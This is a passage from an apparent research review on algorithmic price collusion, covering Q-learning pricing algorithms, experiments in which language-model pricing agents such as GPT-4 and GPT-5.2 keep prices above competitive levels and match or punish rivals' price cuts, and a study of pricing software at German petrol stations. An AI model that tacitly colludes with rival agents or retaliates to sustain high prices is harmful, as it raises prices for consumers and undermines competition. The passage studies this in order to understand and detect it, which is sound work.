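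The most direct test of deterrence is whether any deviation would be profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each algorithm's best response to its partner's fixed policy. The single-period cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best response, which could keep deviating for as long as that was profitable, raised discounted profits by 17.5% on average. The partner's reaction therefore makes the single-period cut unprofitable, but an opponent that plans ahead can still profit by deviating from the high price. The algorithms don't find this better policy because they have stopped exploring, like the entrant that never tests a threat.

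This is hard to reconcile with the finding that half of the original pairs played best responses on-path. Only one of the 1,024 new pairs did. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the original calculation checked only whether changing a single price would be profitable, which would miss profitable series of changes. Their algorithms also trained for a fixed two million periods rather than until the policies had settled. When they trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best response was still 10.4%, but five pairs are too few to show how often such policies are in equilibrium.

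When algorithms from different training runs were matched, average prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels, so the policies depend heavily on the partner they trained with. The original pairs may still have used punishment, because two algorithms could learn to punish each other in a way that doesn't work with a new partner.

### Language models that set prices

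Few firms could let an algorithm experiment for hundreds of thousands of periods, but a language model can start setting prices at once. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 play the same pricing game for 300 periods. Each copy saw the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with plans and insights it had written for itself. The researchers prompted each copy to seek high long-run profit but didn't give it the demand formula or suggest cooperating with its rival.

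The researchers ran each of two prompts 21 times. The first repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged 1.69 with the second prompt. They were higher with the first, and profits were close to the monopoly level. In a 2026 repeat with the first prompt, the newer GPT-5.2 set an average price of 1.79.

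*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found a weaker version of the effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive price.

The program that runs a model can matter as much as the prompt. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market in which the firm with the lowest price gets every customer. Models that chose a new price every period from the full record of both firms' prices could keep prices high against a copy of themselves. Models that received summaries of their own past profits, and chose a set of price probabilities only every 25 periods, moved towards competitive prices. This may be because profit summaries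 make it harder to see how a rival responded to a particular price, but the two designs also differ in several other ways.

High prices also depend on who the rival is. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested agents that used the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long horizon, and "myopic" ones over a short horizon:

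| Agents in the market | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient and one myopic | 10% |
| Two myopic | about 0% |
| Two with unequal access to the rival's past prices | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learner with a fixed policy | 2% |
| A patient model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |

Keppo and colleagues had predicted the effects of patience and data access from a model with grim triggers, in which an impatient firm has more to gain from cheating and a firm with poor data can't reliably detect cheating. The results fit that model, but they could also have another explanation. The mixed pair's 10% is roughly halfway between the figures for the two matched pairs, as it would be if each agent kept its usual price regardless of its opponent.

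### What the models write and what they do

Fish and colleagues looked for signs of deterrence in the models' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The prompt that led to higher prices produced more of these sentences.

To test whether such reasoning affected prices, the researchers restarted finished runs from an early period, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and deleted its other notes. The model's next price rose by an average of 0.039, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Deleting the notes can't fully explain this increase, because sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered prices by 0.038. The models' plans therefore influenced their prices. But a model can wrongly predict that its rival would start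 a price war.

The evidence that the rivals would have retaliated is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how a model's price varied with its rival's previous price. Under the first prompt, the model charged about 0.10 less when the rival's previous price was 1.00 lower. If the same rate applied to the cut from 1.92 to 1.66 in the earlier example, the rival would lower its price by only 0.03. Even if prices returned gradually to their earlier level, the firm that made the cut would lose less than 3 in later periods, compared with its immediate gain of 7.5.

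Prices can also move together without punishment. According to Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, a firm that maximises only its current profit lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit its rival cuts. When they told gpt-oss-20b, an open model, to consider only the current period, the same kind of estimate gave a response of 0.21. Garra's results also weaken the link between retaliation and high prices, because DeepSeek-V3.1 responded more strongly to its rival under the prompt that led to lower prices.

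Tran and Yu instead forced price cuts on language models. They copied a running market, including the agents' notes and the random numbers that would determine their later outputs, and made one agent cut its price by 10% in the copy. They then compared the rival's next prices in the two versions. GPT-5.2 matched the cut almost exactly, lowering its price by 1.01 for every 1 the other agent cut. A firm maximising its current profit would have lowered its price by 0.37. GPT-5.2 didn't match the cut when told to consider only the current period, which suggests that its response depended on taking later profits into account.

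Even so, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and the effect of a price cut on the profit of the agent that made it was too noisy to establish that cutting was unprofitable. The sessions were shorter than those of Fish and colleagues, and prices were still falling at the end of two of them. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Open models mentioned them in up to 16% of theirs, but none retaliated when Tran and Yu forced a price cut.

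In another experiment, Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, against different rivals. One version faced tit-for-tat, a program that copied the model's last price. Another faced a program that often undercut it. When paired with copies of themselves, both versions charged about twice their costs and earned nearly the same profits. But the version trained against tit-for-tat ignored a rival's forced 10% price cut, so the cut was profitable. The other version matched the cut, which then lost money. The prices and profits before the cut did not reveal that the first version had learned to avoid provoking a rival, while the second had learned to respond when a rival cut its price.

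The second result was fragile, since only four of nine training runs produced pairs that kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable. No run learned to start the costly price war that would have stopped the undercutting program, even though this would have earned more than matching the program's cuts. Each run tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cut. Forcing the model to start some price wars during training taught it to start them, but mostly in situations like the forced ones.

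### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used it, so they searched each station's price record for an abrupt change in behaviour typical of algorithmic pricing. Most of the changes occurred around 2017.

Comparing stations with and without the software could be misleading, because the local conditions that lead a station to adopt it may also affect the station's margin (its price minus its costs). The researchers therefore predicted whether each station would adopt the software from adoption decisions at its brand's headquarters. This separates the software's effect from that of local conditions, as long as the headquarters' decision affects a station's margin only through the station's own adoption.

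Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software had simply estimated demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did, according to a 2020 version of the study by Assad and colleagues. Keppo and colleagues suggest that different kinds of algorithm may be unable to coordinate with each other, which would fit their results with language models and Q-learners.

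The pattern is consistent with the programs having learned to punish price cuts, but also with their having synchronised their prices or stopped exploring other prices too early. When a station lowers its price and its neighbour follows, the neighbour may be punishing it, protecting its own sales, or reacting to the same fall in wholesale costs. If neither station ever undercuts the other, the data contain no responses to undercutting.

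Researchers would need to know how one station's program would have responded to a price cut that the other station didn't make. Tran and Yu suggest testing a deployed agent in a replica of its market or, if nobody can copy the agent, comparing price cuts across similar markets. The second method would give less precise results, and a station's owner would have to agree to cut its price on purpose.
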